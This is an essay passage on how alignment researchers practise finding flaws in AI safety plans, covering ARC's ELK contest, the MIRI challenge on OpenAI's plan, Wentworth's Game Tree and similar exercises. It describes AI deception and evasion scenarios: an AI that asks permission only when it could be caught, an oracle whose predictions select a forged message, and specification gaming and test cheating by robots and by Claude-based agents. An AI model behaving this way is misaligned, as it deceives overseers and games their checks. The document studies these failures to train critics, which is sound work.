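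The similarity of the proposals mattered little for recruiting, because someone who independently thinks of an approach that ARC spent months reaching has shown ability, even if ARC learns nothing from the proposal. ARC said in the rules that it wasn't trying to reward only new ideas.

A participant who later reviewed the ELK contest mostly valued seeing how ARC proposed and broke its own strategies. The reviewer also found that having to explain why a strategy might produce a dishonest reporter made the alignment problem clearer. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly over 500. Some attended weekend retreats about it. A friend whom the reviewer invited to Berkeley to work on ELK later took a research residency at Anthropic.

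The reviewer also recalled people being confused about whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and about how anyone could have built the predictor safely in the first place. The reviewer wasn't persuaded that one counterexample should rule out a proposal, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much each reduced the chance of misalignment. The reviewer also worried that having so many newcomers work on one problem had reduced the amount of independent thinking. This is one person's recollection, and people who gave up early were unlikely to write reviews.

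### The challenge to criticise OpenAI's plan

ARC's entrants were mainly builders, but in December 2022 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares asked the public to act as breakers of OpenAI's published plan for alignment research. OpenAI planned to train AI systems with human feedback, then train them to help humans evaluate other systems, and eventually have them do alignment research themselves. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, their MIRI colleague Rob explained that Yudkowsky and Soares might write up their own objections. They wanted readers to publish objections first and make the MIRI critique unnecessary.

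Soares called the challenge a chance for people to prove that they would have noticed the problems without MIRI. Yudkowsky asked entrants to say which points they had heard from someone at MIRI. The challenge is therefore a rough test of whether critics can find flaws independently, which ARC's contest didn't examine.

One reader spent about two hours writing a list of thirteen numbered items, leaving one blank as a reminder that no such list is complete. The reader believed that three of the points were original and that three came more or less directly from MIRI. The reader was unsure about the other seven but thought two or three of them might have been possible without MIRI, which would make five or six of the thirteen independent of MIRI.

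The most useful point on the list, which the reader credited to MIRI, was that OpenAI had no way to notice if its assumptions were false. One assumption was that OpenAI could use AI assistants to speed up alignment research without speeding up AI development just as much. The reader wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and decide in advance how it would change course, which applies deep security to a research plan.

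Criticisms need testing too, as a mistake in the same list shows. Its author claimed that if there would be enough time to solve alignment even with everyone using AI assistants, researchers could solve it without the assistants. Another reader pointed out that researchers might be too slow on their own but fast enough with help. The author agreed that the claim was false as written and replaced it with a more careful one.

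Another reader argued that OpenAI could select AI systems only by their behaviour, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave well during testing whatever it wanted. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and that an aligned system would never fail a test while a misaligned one would fail one in ten. Passing 30 tests would then raise the chance that the system is aligned to about 72 per cent. If a misaligned system would also pass every test, the chance would stay at 10 per cent however many tests the system passed. ARC's two reporters pose the same problem.

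A third reader argued that AI critics meant to help humans find flaws would have to produce every strong criticism of an answer, because the system they were checking could learn to exploit whatever they missed. The same reader was sure that language models couldn't advance alignment research, partly because they were bad at mathematics and long chains of reasoning. Those were reasonable complaints about the models of 2022, but they no longer describe the best models.

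Longer replies followed. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* took about a week to write and was its author's first written critique of an alignment plan. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* used a management checklist for whether goals are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and concluded that we should expect the plan to fail. A vague goal is a good reason to ask for more detail, but it isn't a counterexample to the plan.

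Soares published part of his own answer in March 2023 as *Deep Deceptiveness*, which describes a kind of problem he thought had gone largely unrecognised, including in the plans of OpenAI, DeepMind's alignment team and Anthropic. Johnson and Anand summarise his example in student slides with the same title. An AI is designing a bacterium and sends instructions to a laboratory run by humans. Its developers have trained it against every hint of deception. When the humans' reviews cause delays, the training blocks the thought of cutting them out, but not general problem-solving, such as starting a separate process to deal with the delay. Soares worries that a series of such steps could lead to deception even if no single step looks deceptive.

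Several readers had also warned about deception, but they mostly imagined an AI that already had the wrong aims and hid them. Soares described how deception could develop in an AI that had learned not to think about it, a possibility readers missed in the replies described here.

That doesn't prove they were worse critics. Soares published only a fragment, and he chose a problem he thought others had missed. He also had more than three months to read their answers. In a fairer test, he and Yudkowsky would have written down all their objections before the challenge began, and someone else would have compared the two sets.

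### Paying the breakers

One LessWrong commenter thinks alignment has too few breakers because builders have more to gain. Anyone who solves alignment will be famous, whereas a critic annoys people and doesn't even look clever, since most proposals are supposedly easy to break. He suspects this is why Yudkowsky has found it hard to replace himself. He had offered $1,000 to anyone who changed his mind and got no takers.

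The offer appeared only on the commenter's profile page, and the person he was talking to, who had run security exercises, hadn't known about it. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had gained much of his status by breaking other people's plans. In computer security, people who break systems have their own conferences and leaderboards, and companies pay bounties to those who find flaws. He suggested offering bounties for breaking alignment proposals and raising them until somebody succeeded.

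ARC mostly paid people for proposing solutions, although its rules allowed prizes for proposals that included new counterexamples. Entrants could even describe a broad idea and explain why every version of it would fail. ARC paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal, including those that won nothing. Someone who thinks they have a 10 per cent chance of winning a $1,000 bounty can expect only $100 on average, so they would need another reason to spend a week on it.

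Prizes can also reward people who help with other people's ideas. One early winner thought he would have been half as likely to come up with his proposal without a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25 per cent of the prize, and believed ARC had done so. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he explains that he calculated this share using the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and half of the value if he comes second, so his average is a quarter.

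Prize money may not be enough to sustain an open contest. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40 entries in its first round, then 37, 12 and 10 in the next three. Its organisers noted that it lacked prestige and took up a lot of their time. A prize for criticism would probably take more time to run, because somebody has to decide whether each objection identifies a real flaw.

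An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret. Suppose a proposal has a 5 per cent chance of being sound, and breakers would find the flaw in an unsound one 80 per cent of the time. If nobody claims the bounty, the chance that the proposal is sound rises to about 21 per cent. If breakers would find the flaw 99 per cent of the time, it rises to 84 per cent. The person with security experience warned that breakers might run out of ideas and that people would mistake this for the builders' success.

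Neither ARC's contest nor the OpenAI challenge estimated how many flaws its participants would find. Neither gave them an unfamiliar plan to criticise before they started and another when they finished, so it is unclear whether a prizewinner learned a great deal in those weeks or was just as good at the beginning.

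## How do mentors run propose-and-break exercises with trainees?

A mentor who works with the same people for several weeks can have them build plans as well as break them. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth did this with trainees in MATS (then SERI MATS), a programme that places newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors.

Wentworth thinks most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas. He guessed that about 75 per cent of those from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, which was also OpenAI's plan. People who prefer theory tend to reinvent methods in which an AI infers what humans want, and he began with one himself. He estimated, from very limited data, that newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. He believes they get there much faster if they look for problems with their own plans.

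### The Alignment Game Tree

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth describes an exercise called the Game Tree of Alignment, which a group writes as a nested list in a shared document:

1. List strategies for aligning AI. A group that doesn't know where to begin can use the well-known ones.
2. Under each strategy, write how it fails. Under each failure, write a fix, then how the fix fails, and so on.
3. Where a strategy depends on an assumption about the world, write down the evidence for and against it.
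4. When the tree becomes unmanageable, look for problems or strategies that appear on many branches, and merge them.

If a group lists ten strategies, three failures for each, two fixes for each failure and three failures for each fix, it already has 280 entries by the fourth step. In the summer of 2022, about 15 people shared one document. Wentworth found it "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained that they couldn't manage it. He suggested assigning some people only to break plans, and perhaps using sticky notes on a wall.

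Wentworth hopes the recurring problems will show newcomers what to work on. His example is ontology identification, the problem of matching the concepts inside an AI to the ones people use. The same problem makes ARC's reporter hard to train. Wentworth says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all arrived at it by very different routes, and that Christiano got there within months of adopting the builder-breaker method. This is modest evidence for the exercise, since it concerns one experienced researcher and Wentworth already believed it was the right problem.

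*Alignment Game Tree*, a filled-in example of the exercise, has seven proposals. One is an AI with limited resources and a five-minute timer. The breaker replies that the AI could hand its task to another five-minute AI, and so on forever, or to an AI with no limits. The builder suggests banning successors, which requires an exact definition of a successor, or confining the AI so that its computing power really is limited. A third fix is to make the AI care about finishing within five minutes, so that delegating would score worse. The breaker suspects that defining this may be as hard as aligning the AI.

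That last objection is the most useful one on the branch because it shows that the fix has brought back the original problem. Many of the others are weaker. Five begin "How do we know", as in "How do we know that smarter AI remains aligned?", which is a request for evidence rather than a counterexample.

The repetition is still informative, because most of these questions are about what a trained network has come to value and how anyone could tell. One proposal is meant to answer them by mapping a network's goals and discarding networks with bad ones, but no objections are listed under it. The next branch is about what happens if people can't interpret an AI's goals, which would also seriously undermine the mapping plan. Merging the branches would have put that objection next to the plan.

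### A second tree, four weeks later

Wentworth ran the exercise differently with another group in late 2022. A participant's diary, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, describes online workshops of about an hour, four days a week for six weeks. On the first day, pairs found something about alignment they disagreed on, discussed it for ten minutes, then changed partners. They weren't allowed to reuse a disagreement.

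The trainees wrote their first Game Tree on the second day, in groups of two or three. One person listed as many proposals as possible while the others tried to break them, and Wentworth told the trainees to aim for breadth. One participant found that this required knowing many proposals and their weaknesses by heart, and recommended that beginners look up descriptions as they go.

The second tree came in the fifth week. Beforehand, Wentworth asked everyone to look at published objections, including Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, and to choose whatever most directly challenged their favourite strategies. The groups then asked which failures kept appearing across different proposals. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints", meaning core problems he thinks researchers have to face directly.

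The trainees wrote one tree before this reading and one after it, so a mentor could compare the two. A new objection in the second tree that closely follows the reading shows that the trainee can apply somebody else's point. A new objection that isn't in the reading is more interesting, although the trainee may have heard it from a colleague.

Other workshops applied the same habit to different material:

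- Trainees read the abstracts of experimental papers and explained how each experiment might fail to measure what its researchers thought it measured.
- They defined the "boundary" of an agent mathematically, with as few assumptions as possible, then looked for mistakes in one group's definition and asked what would go wrong if they relied on it.
- They looked for real-world evidence about an alignment strategy. For AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, the nearest comparison was a jury trial. Wentworth thinks the mistakes juries make are a pretty bad sign for debate. The participant was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first.

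Wentworth leaves criticism out of the stage where somebody is trying to turn a vague intuition into mathematics. He assigns a partner who asks for concrete examples and repeats the idea back, but doesn't suggest failures or solutions. He thinks ideas at that stage are brittle, and that a partner can easily replace one with a different idea by accident. The partner should still be annoying about asking for examples, and he says almost nobody is annoying enough.

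### Training a "shoulder John"

The summer group also spent two days on an exercise called "train a shoulder John" and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. A shoulder advisor is a mental model that predicts a real person's reactions well enough to consult when that person isn't there. Wentworth gave the trainees intensive feedback on the first two days so they could build such a model of him.

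For the rest of the programme he said little about whether their ideas were right, because he didn't want them to make a habit of deferring to him. He wants trainees to find the holes in their own plans and revise them without being told. He therefore thinks people should generally do these exercises with peers, whose judgement they will readily question, and only occasionally hear from someone more experienced.

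One critic worried that too many alignment researchers already have a "shoulder Eliezer", an imagined Yudkowsky who pushes them to think in a crude version of his concepts. Wentworth answered that he had called the exercise "training a shoulder advisor" to keep his views separate from the trainees' own. He recalled several conversations in which he disagreed with a participant, who replied that his "John model" had said the same thing. The participant could evidently predict Wentworth's objection without accepting it. But this example involves only one person and doesn't show which of them was right.

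Another reader pointed out that a mentor who quickly explains why an idea won't work may himself be mistaken, and that a newcomer is less likely to notice this in conversation than when reading a paper. A mentor could reduce that risk by waiting to speak until the trainee has written down her own objection to the plan, the objection she expects from him, and whether she agrees with it. She would then have a record of what she thought before he influenced her.

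Wentworth considered the shoulder exercises relatively demanding and didn't think most groups should copy them. A participant's diary from late 2022 lists no days spent on these exercises, but near the end of the course people presented their plans and got feedback from him. The participant enjoyed this but thought most of the value came from Wentworth's incidental remarks, which people could also get by reading his posts. A more concrete plan would probably have made the session more useful.

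### Breaking an oracle

An exercise from 2023 has two roles, a builder and a breaker. One person can play both, although the designer also ran it as a workshop and considers discussion important. The builder writes a plausible story of how humanity avoids extinction or loss of control caused by AGI. The story can rely on government policy as well as technology. The breaker then adds detail to the story until it fails, and the builder tries to repair it. Players have to use their own understanding and ignore the thought that cleverer people probably disagree. The exercise partly makes up for researchers being unable to test their ideas on an AGI, since none exists.

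The designer's example begins with a proposal to build an oracle, a system that only makes predictions, instead of an AI that acts in the world. An oracle would be valuable, and the builder argues that it would have no agency and so no reason to act against people.

The breaker asks what the developers will do with the oracle. If a competitor builds an AGI that acts in the world six months later, that AGI could still cause a catastrophe, however safe the oracle is, and nothing in the proposal would prevent it.

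In the repaired proposal, the developers train the oracle to answer questions such as "Will research programme X have catastrophic consequences?" and to predict what would happen if they talked to a particular person about stopping. The oracle could then warn them that a competitor was close to deploying something dangerous and help them persuade the competitor to stop.

The published example ends with this repair, but a breaker could continue. Suppose the developers write 1,000 possible messages to the competitor, ask the oracle how likely each one is to work, and send the one with the highest score. The best honest message has a 40 per cent chance of success, while one with forged evidence has a 90 per cent chance. The oracle predicts both correctly, and the developers send the forgery. The oracle had no goal of deceiving anyone, but the developers made it part of a planner like the SmartVault's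 when they searched its predictions for the best result.

A builder might add a second question, "Does this message contain anything false?" That blocks the forgery, but not a threat or a true statement that starts a panic. The original argument assumed that a system which only predicts can't produce dangerous plans, and this is false once somebody uses its predictions to choose among plans. The developers could ask the oracle only for warnings and never use it to choose actions. They would then need another way to stop the competitor, so removing the assumption brings back the first flaw.

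The exercise also includes advice for people who get stuck. A builder with no ideas can describe how she expects things to go wrong and try to fix that, or find an optimist and borrow a plan. A breaker with no objections can show the proposal to other people. One reader suggested that the breaker start by imagining how a human would defeat the plan, to keep the attack concrete. If no human could, the breaker can imagine one who thinks ten times as fast and can make ten copies of himself.

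### Soares's game about deployment

Nate Soares proposed a narrower game in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* explains their disagreement about training an AI to simulate an alignment researcher. Soares thinks training an AI to do research good enough to matter would be dangerous for deep reasons.

In his game, the breaker describes how the trained AI could stop avoiding dangerous actions after deployment. The builder answers that training would already have penalised an AI that stupid, because some situation in the training data would have exposed it. The breaker can then describe a more sophisticated failure, or name something else the AI could have learned that would still lead to the original failure.

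In an invented round, the AI has learned to imitate a researcher called Alice. The breaker says that after deployment the AI will take extra computing power without permission. The builder replies that the training data includes many cases in which Alice asked permission first. The breaker suggests that the AI learned to ask only when a system demanded approval, and that it will find a system that doesn't. The builder adds training cases with systems that don't demand approval. The breaker then suggests that the AI learned to ask only when somebody could find out. The builder can't add cases that penalise this, because nobody could find out what the AI did in them.

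Soares, as breaker, wins if the builder has to rely on exotic and unlikely training data, as in that last step. The builder wins if the breaker has to claim that the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the remaining failures would happen so late that people could first use the AI for a "pivotal act", an action big enough to end the danger from other AI systems. The players may well disagree about what counts as unlikely or unnatural, and the game has no referee to settle such disagreements.

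In an answer quoted under *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Soares complains that people who expect the builder to win generally don't show him a game that the builder wins. They argue instead that nobody knows what will happen. His complaint is fair to someone who claims that a training plan is safe, but less fair to someone who only doubts his confidence that it will fail, because that person doesn't need to show that the builder can win. One reader wanted a group to play the game for a while and publish the results, which would at least show how often two players agree on who won.

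### Problems for applicants

Vivek Hebbar, a MATS mentor, used a set of alignment problems in 2022 to select people to work with him and Soares. The problems were also a contest, and MIRI offered prizes of around $5,000 for excellent answers.

In the first problem, applicants chose an existing proposal and a specific task for the AI, such as driving a car, and described the training process as concretely as they could. They then picked two or three of Yudkowsky's arguments for doom and wrote about 250 words on each, explaining what it meant for the proposal, whether it was valid and what exactly would go wrong. They also had to look for loopholes in each argument, which gives them some protection against learning to raise false alarms.

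After that, they suggested one change that might get around one of the arguments, and said whether it would work. If it wouldn't, they had to judge whether similar attempts might succeed or whether some fundamental obstacle ruled them all out. In an optional last part, they considered whether several fatal flaws shared a deeper cause, and what was the broadest class of proposals that these flaws ruled out.

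In the second problem, applicants had to design an AI that would make as much diamond as possible, a goal that replaced human values, using a computer with unlimited speed and memory. They wrote the design, preferably in detailed pseudocode, and listed every difficulty they noticed. They then imagined that they had run the design and it had failed, and explained how. Wentworth's late-2022 group did a similar exercise with an imaginary, infinitely fast computer on a USB stick. Since computing power is unlimited in these exercises, any remaining difficulty must lie elsewhere. The participant who kept the diary couldn't get far enough into writing such a program to reach the interesting obstacles.

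The third problem was meant to find people who could explain research well. Applicants summarised a proposal in at most 100 words, then explained in at most another 100 what had to be true of the world for it to work. The second summary is close to Yudkowsky's exercise of writing down a safety story's assumptions as neutral facts, and it requires deep security more directly than any other task described here.

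### Choosing the rules

| Exercise | Who breaks the plan? | Do trainees object before reading or hearing an expert's objections? | How many patches? | When do they name a shared failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Tree, summer 2022 | The whole group | Yes, unless they already know them | No limit | When the tree is unmanageable |
| Game Tree, late 2022 | One or two partners | In the first tree, but not the second | No limit | In the second tree |
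| 2023 exercise | The builder, then other people | Yes | No limit | No fixed point, since patterns should emerge with practice |
| Soares's game | The opponent | Depends on the opponent | No limit, but far-fetched answers lose | Never |
| Hebbar's first problem | The applicant | No, they start from Yudkowsky's list | One | At the end, if they choose |

Having someone other than the builder attack a plan is good practice for ordinary paranoia, because that person has no reason to protect the plan and will probably think of attacks the builder missed. But the builder may come to rely on them. Builders who try to break their own plans have to doubt their own reasoning, which is harder and is part of deep security. A group could combine the two methods by giving the builder ten minutes to attack the plan before anyone else speaks.

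Starting from an expert's list of objections makes it easier for trainees to practise applying them. Hebbar's applicants had to work out what a general warning meant for a specific training process, which is a real skill. They got less practice at noticing problems that nobody had pointed out, and a mentor who wants to train that skill has to withhold the list.

Letting the builder patch a plan without limit mostly trains ordinary paranoia. In the five-minute AI example, the builder answered each objection and the tree got longer, but the plan didn't need fewer assumptions. Hebbar's limit of one change works better because the applicant must then say whether further changes could help. Wentworth and Demski both warn that one failure may point to many others, and Wentworth says newcomers often forget this and dismiss the failure as unlikely. A mentor could therefore allow a second patch only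 if the builder names the assumption that the first failure disproved.

The Game Tree moves from ordinary paranoia towards deep security when the group looks for a failure that its branches share. The group may never get to this step if it waits until the end of a long session, but if it starts too early, it has only a few branches to compare and may repeat a problem that everybody has read about. Wentworth's second group had a whole workshop for the step, which seems better. Soares's game doesn't include it, but every round attacks the assumption that good behaviour in training will continue afterwards. The game's individual moves are ordinary paranoia, but a player who has lost several rounds may start to ask whether any training data could support that assumption.

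### What mentors and trainees report

Wentworth's "very tentative and subjective impression" was that the summer programme saved the median participant about three of the five years. Their project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of people three years further on. He was training roughly a dozen people and had no comparison group. He judged their ideas by his own view of which problems matter, so participants who had merely adopted his opinions would have looked more mature to him, whether or not they had become more skilled. One reader thought some of his "bad ideas" were reasonable research topics that newcomers had mistaken for solutions.

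In *MATS Models* he was more cautious about the individual workshops. People reported getting a lot of value from doing each one once, but he had no idea how often to repeat them or whether they taught lasting skills. To judge progress more generally, he suggested watching how often people change projects because they have changed their minds. He warned that this would stop working if people started changing projects to look good.

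In their accounts, trainees are positive about the course but less so about some of its exercises. The diarist came away with a better sense of which skills Wentworth values, several exercises to repeat, and a preference for theory and writing over experiments. A second participant struggled to finish the same exercises in time. Wentworth agreed that many of them needed more time and attention than he had given.

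*How (not) to choose a research project*, by Garrett, Chu and Johannes, describes their three weeks with Wentworth in the second round of MATS. They spent the first week choosing a project and decided to look for a general method of finding exact definitions for intuitive concepts. They started with examples such as roundness, or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile, and hoped the method would also work for optimization and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it). An idea this ambitious is worth trying to break before a team spends weeks on it.

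Breaking plans may also not be the skill researchers most lack. A commenter on the exchange between Soares and Karnofsky says Soares thinks progress depends mainly on noticing where one's ideas are wrong and letting go of them. The commenter thinks competent researchers replace the wrong parts fairly quickly, and that finding a correct idea among so many possibilities takes longer. If so, a trainee could become very good at the Game Tree without having any useful ideas to put in it.

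One question in the discussion of *The serious people are in War Mode*, a retrospective on the ninth round of MATS, is how far participants should put their project ahead of job applications and networking. Exercises would take time from all three. Wentworth's late-2022 course had roughly 24 hours of workshops over six weeks but spent only about two of them on the Game Trees, so a mentor could try that part without giving up much research time.

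## Can practice work when nobody can check the answer?

A trainee who breaks a cipher knows she succeeded because she can read the message. Finding a flaw in a plan for aligning future AI rarely brings that kind of proof, because the AI doesn't exist yet and somebody has to judge the objection by argument. A trainee could play a hundred rounds of builder and breaker, become faster and more confident, and still not know whether her objections are more accurate.

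### When experience produces skill

For much of their careers, the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they report that they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions, and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think this was because the task was impossible.

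Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century doctor had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He was often right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

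Propose-and-break exercises only partly meet these conditions. Some failures recur across many plans, so a breaker can learn to recognise them, but nobody knows whether the same cues will be reliable for much more capable AI. Trainees can also easily get more practice than Wentworth's late-2022 group had with its Game Trees.

Feedback is the main problem. A mentor can respond within seconds, but the trainee then learns what the mentor thinks, which may be wrong. ARC's reporter had a similar problem, since it could score perfectly by simulating the human who labelled its answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training AI systems to do alignment research using human approval leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A person who practises for a mentor's approval could likewise develop the mentor's blind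 spots.

The breaker gets better feedback on whether a counterexample is consistent with the plan's stated assumptions, because two careful people can usually settle that. Kahneman and Klein point out that weaker chess players can see why a champion's move is good once someone explains it, even if they would never have found it. Many counterexamples are also easier to understand than to find. But the trainee still doesn't learn whether the failure would happen in a real system, and she gets no feedback at all on flaws that she and her mentor both miss.

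### Planning a puzzle in advance

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, has tried to give people faster feedback on their assumptions. He uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players normally experiment to find out how a level works. Arnold asks participants to plan the whole solution before making any moves, write down the steps and give each one a probability. If they don't know how something works, he recommends making two or three guesses.

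He tried this separately with three fairly young alignment researchers. Each reached a level that looked impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They hadn't otherwise thought the assumption likely, but they gave it about a 70 per cent chance and went ahead. When it proved wrong, each tried a second assumption and then a third, and all nine predictions failed. Their confidence stayed at about 70 per cent, though one researcher eventually went down to 60.

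The nine failed assumptions are much weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. In that case, if each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, all nine would fail only about twice in 100,000 tries. But they came from three people, and someone who has misunderstood a level will probably keep guessing wrong. If we count only each person's first guess, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. The count also leaves out some easier levels that participants had solved by the same method, which Arnold forgot to mention when he first described the exercise.

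A later group did better, and one member produced a correct plan on the first attempt. But Arnold had included more experienced people in that group, so the improvement doesn't show that the exercise teaches anything.

Readers also disagreed about what the failures meant. One pointed out that the level must have a solution, so "this has to be true or the level is impossible" is a fairly good reason for a belief. The researchers' mistake was thinking they had ruled out everything else. People planning for AI have no guarantee that a solution exists, which makes the same reasoning more dangerous. Another reader thought the results were an equally good argument for distrusting predictions of doom, which also depend on abstract reasoning about unfamiliar things. A third replied that the participants had made the more specific mistake of believing whatever their plan needed. Breakers might make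 the opposite mistake and believe whatever defeats a plan, but everybody in Arnold's exercise was a builder.

Three people can't show how common this mistake is among alignment researchers. The exercise is still useful practice, because somebody writes down an assumption, commits to a number and finds out within minutes whether the assumption was true.

### Problems with known answers

A mentor can get similar feedback from ciphers if some of them are sound. If every cipher has a flaw, the trainee learns that "it's broken" is always the right answer. The one-time pad is a good sound cipher to include. It combines a message bit by bit with a key of the same length, and nobody can break it if the key is random, secret and used only once.

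The mentor could hand out ten ciphers, some proper one-time pads and others that violate one of those conditions. For example, two messages might share a key. Combining the two encrypted messages then cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the originals, which codebreakers can often separate. To sort the ciphers correctly, the trainee has to ask what each one's security depends on. Computer programs are less convenient because a mentor can plant a bug but can rarely promise that a program has none.

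A mathematical argument can be wrong even when each step follows from the one before. Suppose N is the largest positive whole number. Its square is also a whole number, so N² can't be larger than N. Dividing both by N shows that N is at most 1, so 1 is the largest whole number. The error is the initial assumption that a largest whole number exists, and a trainee who only checks the steps will miss it. An alignment plan can have the same flaw if it starts by assuming that training will produce an honest system.

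Practising on old alignment proposals is closer to the real task. ARC published its contest results with a counterexample for each group of ideas, so a trainee could read an idea, write her own objection and then look at ARC's. However, she would be comparing her answer with ARC's opinion. Kahneman and Klein accept the judgement of colleagues as a sign of expertise only if there is evidence that it reflects something objective. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists once widely believed, wrongly, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether.

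The thirteen image-recognition defences that Tramèr and colleagues got around are better material, because the attacks on them worked. A trainee could read about a defence, predict how somebody would defeat it, and compare her prediction with the published attack. In both cases, the mentor has to find out whether the trainee already knows the answer and include some plans or claims that held up.

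### Predicting what training will exploit

With a small reward function, the trainee can find the answer herself. She reads the rule that gives a simple AI system points, writes down how she expects the system to exploit it, and then trains the system.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides a suitable example. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of which contain dirt and one a disposal bin. In each of 40 steps, the robot can move one square, vacuum, or put a rug over the dirt beneath it. It can carry one piece of dirt at a time. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the robot earns a point whenever that number goes up. The designer wants the dirt in the bin, but the robot earns nothing for putting it there.

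A trainee can work out a prediction on paper. Suppose the robot is standing on one piece of dirt, another is three moves away, and the bin is three moves from both. Osei's training discounts rewards by 5 per cent per step, so a point earned n steps later is worth 0.95ⁿ. If the robot covers the first piece, then walks to the second and covers it, it earns 1 + 0.95⁴, or about 1.81. If it takes the first piece to the bin before picking up the second, it earns 1 + 0.95⁸, or about 1.66. The trainee should therefore expect the robot to cover the dirt rather than bin it.

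An ordinary paranoid would probably think of the robot sweeping dirt under the rug. Someone looking for the false assumption would ask why a square that doesn't look dirty should mean that the dirt is in the bin. She might then notice that the robot earns its point as soon as it picks up a piece of dirt, so it could also carry that piece around until time runs out.

Osei trained a small neural network on this reward. By the end, the sensor read 23 out of a possible 24, but the robot had delivered nothing. It had covered two pieces of dirt. The sensor starts at 20, so a reading of 23 suggests that a third piece had disappeared from view, presumably because the robot was carrying it. (Osei's accounts for the same run list a gain of only two points, which doesn't fit a reading of 23.)

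The trainee can now take the builder's role. To repair the design, Osei deducted two points each time the robot covered dirt, and two more if it was still carrying some at the end. Osei also added 20 demonstrations of genuine cleaning, because a robot exploring at random is unlikely to discover the whole trip to the bin. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, while the sensor again read 23. Osei concludes that the repair eliminated the gaming. But the record of points still shows one penalty, and since the robot covered nothing, it must have still been carrying a piece at the end.

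These penalties are patches that work only if the designer already knows both tricks. If the designer can measure deliveries, rewarding them removes the assumption about the sensor and leaves nothing to exploit under these rules. A mentor could then change the rules so that the robot can take dirt out of the bin, and ask for a new prediction. The robot could now earn points forever by redelivering the same piece.

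This practice gives rapid feedback, but the answer isn't always clear. The trainee was right if the predicted exploit appears, but if it doesn't, training may just have failed to find it. She should therefore repeat the run several times from different random starting points. Osei trained the robots on a single layout, and another might produce different behaviour.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a similar test for language models that uses an arithmetic puzzle. The model earns its reward when a test program accepts its solution. It can solve the puzzle, change the numbers to make it trivial, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Researchers can easily check whether the solution is correct, so a trainee would know whether the model had cheated.

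Much more capable systems exploit scores as well. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time when its coding task was impossible. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellows programme, gives more detail about how AI agents cheat. The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to correct faults in other models, and scored each method on benchmarks. They hid the test questions from the agents and had another copy of Claude check the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts.

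Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model to get a higher score by luck. Suppose chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of two points. The best of ten runs will then be about three points too high on average, although the model hasn't improved. Most of the safeguards targeted agents that might copy answers or get help from a stronger model. Repeated runs exploited the assumption that a higher score means a better method. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky run of a method that already worked.

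A mentor could give trainees the scoring rules from this study, ask them how an agent would cheat, and then show them what the agents did.

### Work that no benchmark can score

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with benchmarks, such as flattery and deception. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150.

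The study contrasts these problems with ones like ELK, where flawed human judgement could let an AI's mistakes pass unnoticed. It does not claim that agents would do well on those. Another version has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

Bowkis and colleagues say some tasks are hard to judge because they have no clear standard of success and people misjudge them in systematic ways. Examples include deciding what a laboratory test implies about how an AI will behave when it could do serious harm, and combining several pieces of evidence that depend on the same assumption. Scientists in other fields often correct such mistakes by trying again, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous AI before anybody finds the error.

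In much of an alignment critic's work, nobody can check the answer. Benchmarks give trainees the best feedback, but AI agents can get that feedback too. The agents in this study cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. A trainee who practises on benchmarks may therefore be preparing for the part of the job that people will soon no longer need to do.

### Practising on the hard problem anyway

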